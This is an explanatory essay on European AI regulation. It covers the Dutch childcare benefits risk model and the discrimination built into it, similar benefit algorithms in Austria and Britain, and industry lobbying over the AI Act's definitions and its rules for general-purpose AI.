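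The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the 2026 amendments did not delay it. It still does not cover private companies or recorded footage, which the Parliament tried to include in 2023. Data protection law applies to both, but the AI Act's requirements for these systems are among the high-risk rules that the EU postponed to December 2027.

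## Algorithmic discrimination and Brussels lobbying

European arguments about AI ethics in 2021 and 2022 were largely about harm to already disadvantaged people, such as migrants, ethnic minorities and low-income families. The technologies at issue included facial recognition and the software that governments used to distribute benefits and look for fraud.

### Race as a blind spot

On 16 March 2021, five weeks before the Commission proposed the AI Act, Politico published *Europe's artificial intelligence blindspot* (Heikkilä, 2021), about the neglect of race in European AI policy. Heikkilä spoke to the human rights lawyer Nani Jansen Reventlow, whom Harvard's Berkman Klein Center quotes as objecting to the belief that "anything that can be automated is a good thing", because automating prejudice could harm very large groups. The same day, Sarah Chander of EDRi made a similar case in *This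 is the EU's chance to stop racism in artificial intelligence* (2021), warning that the coming proposal might be the last opportunity to prevent harmful uses of AI.

In a separate Politico piece that month, which the Berkman Klein Center also quotes, Reventlow wrote that the EU "can't afford to ignore" a Dutch scandal over childcare benefits. The Dutch government had not said what other blacklists it kept, and it was proposing to use such automated processes on a larger scale.

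Human Rights Watch's *How the EU's Flawed Artificial Intelligence Regulation Endangers the Social Safety Net* describes a less drastic case in Austria. The public employment service predicted jobseekers' chances of finding work from their gender, age, citizenship, health and other factors. It then gave people with middling prospects priority for training and job-search help. The government argued that people with poor prospects needed a different kind of support, and sent them to an agency for people in crisis.

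But the algorithm marked down women over 30, migrants and disabled people. Better data would not solve this problem, because if employers discriminate against these groups, an accurate prediction will give them low scores, and they will get less help finding work.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Politico published Heikkilä's article on the Dutch scandal on 29 March 2022. The next day Alexandra van Huffelen (2022), the Dutch minister for digitalisation, told a conference in Brussels that more than 25,000 people had been wrongly accused of benefit fraud.

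The Dutch state pays part of the childcare costs of parents who work or study. It pays in advance, works out the correct amount later and reclaims any overpayment. The tax authority, which runs the scheme, began scoring applications with a "risk classification model" in 2013. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reconstructs how the model worked.

The authority developed the model by comparing correct past applications with incorrect ones. The model checked each new application against several dozen risk factors and added points for each one that applied, more for some than for others. The authority approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent those with the highest scores to a civil servant.

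One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and not being one raised the score. If a Dutch parent and a Polish parent sent in otherwise identical forms, the Polish parent was more likely to face an investigation.

The government told Amnesty that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. That is hard to accept, since citizenship changed the score. A state may check nationality when a benefit depends on it, but this benefit was open to any parent who lived in the country legally and met the other conditions.

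The model also adjusted itself as results came in, which Amnesty International says created a "discriminatory loop". Suppose officials check 200 of 1,000 foreign applicants and 50 of 1,000 Dutch ones, and in each group find mistakes in a tenth of the forms they check. They record 20 mistakes by foreigners and five by Dutch citizens. A model that learns from those totals will rate foreigners as four times as risky, although both groups make mistakes equally often.

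Once the model had selected a family, the authority stopped its payments. The civil servant who reviewed the case could not see why the score was high. Parents had to send more evidence, but the authority often would not tell them what was missing. It could demand back everything a family had received over a missing signature or a late payment of the parents' share of the costs.

If the authority had labelled a parent a fraudster and the debt was above €3,000, it assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and the parent could not repay in instalments. The poorest families often owed the most, because the state had paid up to 96 percent of their childcare costs but only a third of the richest families'. On a childcare bill of €15,000, a family at the poorest end could owe €14,400, while one at the richest end would owe €5,000.

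Some families lost their homes, and some parents divorced. The scandal brought down the Dutch government in January 2021. By June, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims, and 19,000 of them had received at least €30,000 in compensation. The exact number of families affected was still unknown.

### How much the algorithm was to blame

The model helped choose which families to investigate, but the law and the officials who applied it determined what happened to those families next. The state's own legal advisers had recommended a hardship clause, which would have let officials soften a decision in an extreme case, but Parliament passed the benefits law without one. The tax authority also had to recover enough money to cover its fraud detection costs, so it had a reason to keep pursuing weak cases.

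Officials also discriminated without using the model. After a fraud alert involving 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. Amnesty calls the model a small but important part of the scandal, and a University of Antwerp summary lists legal, political and socio-economic causes alongside it. Without the citizenship question, the harm would have been spread more evenly, but a family that forgot a signature could still have lost everything.

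*The Dutch childcare benefit scandal, institutional racism and algorithms*, a parliamentary question by Delbos-Corfield, Castaldo and colleagues, says the Dutch government admitted on 25 May 2022 that institutional racism in part of the tax administration was the root cause of the scandal. It also says that algorithms treated dual nationality as a sign of fraud. That does not match Amnesty's account of the model, in which someone with both Dutch and Moroccan citizenship would count as Dutch.

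People also often confuse the case with SyRI, a separate Dutch system that combined data from several agencies to score people, mostly in poor neighbourhoods, for fraud risk. The government stopped using SyRI after a court ruled in February 2020 that its secrecy violated the right to privacy. Corporate Europe Observatory mixes up the two cases in its report on AI Act lobbying.

### Would the AI Act have prevented it?

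The proposal classed systems that decide on public benefits as high-risk. If the tax authority developed the model itself, as Amnesty's account suggests, it would have had all the duties of a provider, including examining its data for bias and making sure officials could understand and override the scores. An honest check would have found the citizenship question, and officials could hardly have overseen scores that came without reasons.

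But the tax authority would have done this check itself, while under pressure to show that its fraud detection paid for itself. Human Rights Watch also points out that an agency that buys its software has far fewer duties than one that writes its own. An earlier draft would have let staff ignore a system's output without fear of negative consequences, but the Commission dropped this. Families would have had no right to complain to the regulators. It is also unclear whether the ban on social scoring covers a score that an agency uses only to find benefit fraud.

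The Act might well have exposed the citizenship question years earlier, but it would not have changed the repayment rules, which caused most of the harm.

### Who lobbied, and for what

In March 2024, Heikkilä wrote in MIT Technology Review that she had followed the "lobbying circus" around the Act. In *AI Regulation in the European Union* (2023), Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith analysed 505 responses to the Commission's 2020 consultation from businesses, campaign groups, research institutes and others in the EU. All types of respondent supported some mandatory requirements, but businesses worried less about AI's harms than other respondents and wanted laxer rules. The gap was wider in countries with strong AI industries.

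Businesses knew that the Commission would read their answers, however, and a company that expects regulation may find it wise to sound constructive.

Corporate Europe Observatory later counted at least 565 meetings about the Act between members of the Parliament and business interests, according to Competition Policy International's *Big Tech Calls On EU Not To Regulate General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) found that the technology industry's annual spending on EU lobbying, on all subjects, had risen from €97 million to €113 million. The meeting count excludes the Council, for which no comparable data exist, although Meta said it was "in touch" with national governments.

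The definition of AI determined how much software the Act would cover. The Commission's version included programs that only follow rules a person has written. Companies wanted a narrower law and reasonably argued that a broad definition could impose the cost of AI rules on ordinary software.

A narrow definition of AI can miss harmful systems that use no machine learning, such as the one that calculates Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit. According to Human Rights Watch, the system bases each payment on the wages a person received in one calendar month. Someone paid every four weeks gets two pay packets in one month of the year, so the system treats their income as having doubled and cuts their benefit. People went hungry and fell into debt as a result.

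Corporate Europe Observatory reported that by February 2023 the EU institutions had narrowed the definition of AI. The final Act leaves out software that only carries out rules written by people, so it would probably not cover a calculation like Universal Credit's, but it would cover the Dutch model, which learned from past applications.

Google told the Commission it feared that the Parliament and the Council would add more uses to the high-risk list or too many new criteria for judging risk. More than a hundred campaign groups thought the bans and the high-risk duties were too weak. Technology companies had also lobbied for developers to assess their own high-risk systems, and the Commission proposed this for most listed uses. The lobbying may have helped, but EU product law already relied on self-assessment for many goods, so the Commission could have chosen it anyway.

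The final Act goes further and lets developers decide that a system on the list is not high-risk. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, blames heavy lobbying by industry for this exemption. Regulators are unlikely to have the resources to check these decisions, according to a Verfassungsblog (2024) essay. Systems that profile individuals can't use the exemption, so a copy of the Dutch model would still be high-risk.

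Campaign groups also had successes, including a requirement that some users assess an AI system's impact on fundamental rights. Amnesty had asked the Dutch government for a similar requirement after the benefits scandal.

### The dispute over general-purpose AI

The Commission's proposal left out general-purpose AI. Council minutes that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained show that the Commission saw no need to define it, "as only high-risk use is regulated". Regulating by use works badly for a language model, which has no single use. Suppose a firm uses a Google model to build software that ranks job applicants. The firm must check the training data for bias, but Google has the data and may not know that anyone is using its model for hiring.

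General-purpose AI first appeared in a Council text in November 2021. In 2022 the French presidency proposed giving developers of general-purpose AI lighter duties than those for high-risk systems and letting them check their own compliance. Minutes from May 2022 show that some governments welcomed the idea, while others wanted general-purpose AI to "not be covered by the regulation".

At Politico's "AI & Tech" summit in April 2022, Google vice-president Marian Croak argued publicly that general-purpose models should not have to follow the high-risk rules, and that companies adapting a model for a high-risk task should be responsible for complying. Google sponsored the summit, where the speakers included Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, and Axel Voss, who followed the bill for the EPP. Events were part of Politico's business, and this one let Google, which had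 a great deal at stake, address the people amending the law. There is no evidence that the sponsorship affected Politico's reporting.

In July 2022, Google sent the Commission a paper making the same argument. In it, Google called general-purpose systems "purpose neutral", according to Time. Google also wrote that the rules on data, human oversight and transparency "would be difficult or impossible to meet in practice", according to Corporate Europe Observatory. That autumn, Microsoft told the Czech presidency of the Council that the Act needed no special section on general-purpose AI. Competition Policy International reports that the US government supported the companies' position.

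Google had a point about risk management, since a developer can't list the dangers of uses it doesn't know about. The argument is much weaker for training data, which only the developer can examine. If all the duties fell on the firms that adapt the models, a small European company could be liable for flaws it had no way to find in an American model.

AlgorithmWatch argued that general-purpose models carry risks of their own, which can spread to the many products other companies build on them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from advanced AI, also wanted the Act to cover these models. But the definition the governments settled on in 2022 was broad enough to include translation and speech recognition systems, so it could have affected many companies much smaller than Google.

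In February 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that the institutions would clearly put off the question, which it called "a win for Big Tech". ChatGPT, released in November 2022, helped make AI regulation a subject of broad public debate, as Tallberg and colleagues note. The final Act nevertheless included a chapter on general-purpose AI. It requires developers to give technical information to the companies that build on their models, and it places further safety duties on the makers of the most powerful ones. The companies' lobbying probably delayed these rules and may have softened them.

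### Pressure on the finished law

When negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act in December 2023, Fortune (2023) described both technology lobbyists and rights activists as "pretty dissatisfied". Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) argued in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that the law's success would depend on effective enforcement, which also became a target of lobbying.

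In 2025 lobbyists mainly targeted a code of practice that explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply. According to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions*, a report by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that large technology companies had "structural advantages" from early in the drafting. The US government also pressed Europe directly. Vice-President JD Vance warned at a Paris summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry.

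Some of the pressure came from within Europe. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, called for the EU to suspend the Act's high-risk rules. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, which shares Draghi's concern about costs, reports his claim that the GDPR had raised data costs for European companies by 20 percent relative to American ones. That figure is about a different law, and nobody could yet measure the cost of the high-risk rules because they had not begun to apply.

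EDRi's *One year of the AI Act* accused opponents of using problems implementing the law as a "Trojan horse" to weaken its protections. The EU then postponed high-risk rules, including those for systems that score people applying for benefits.
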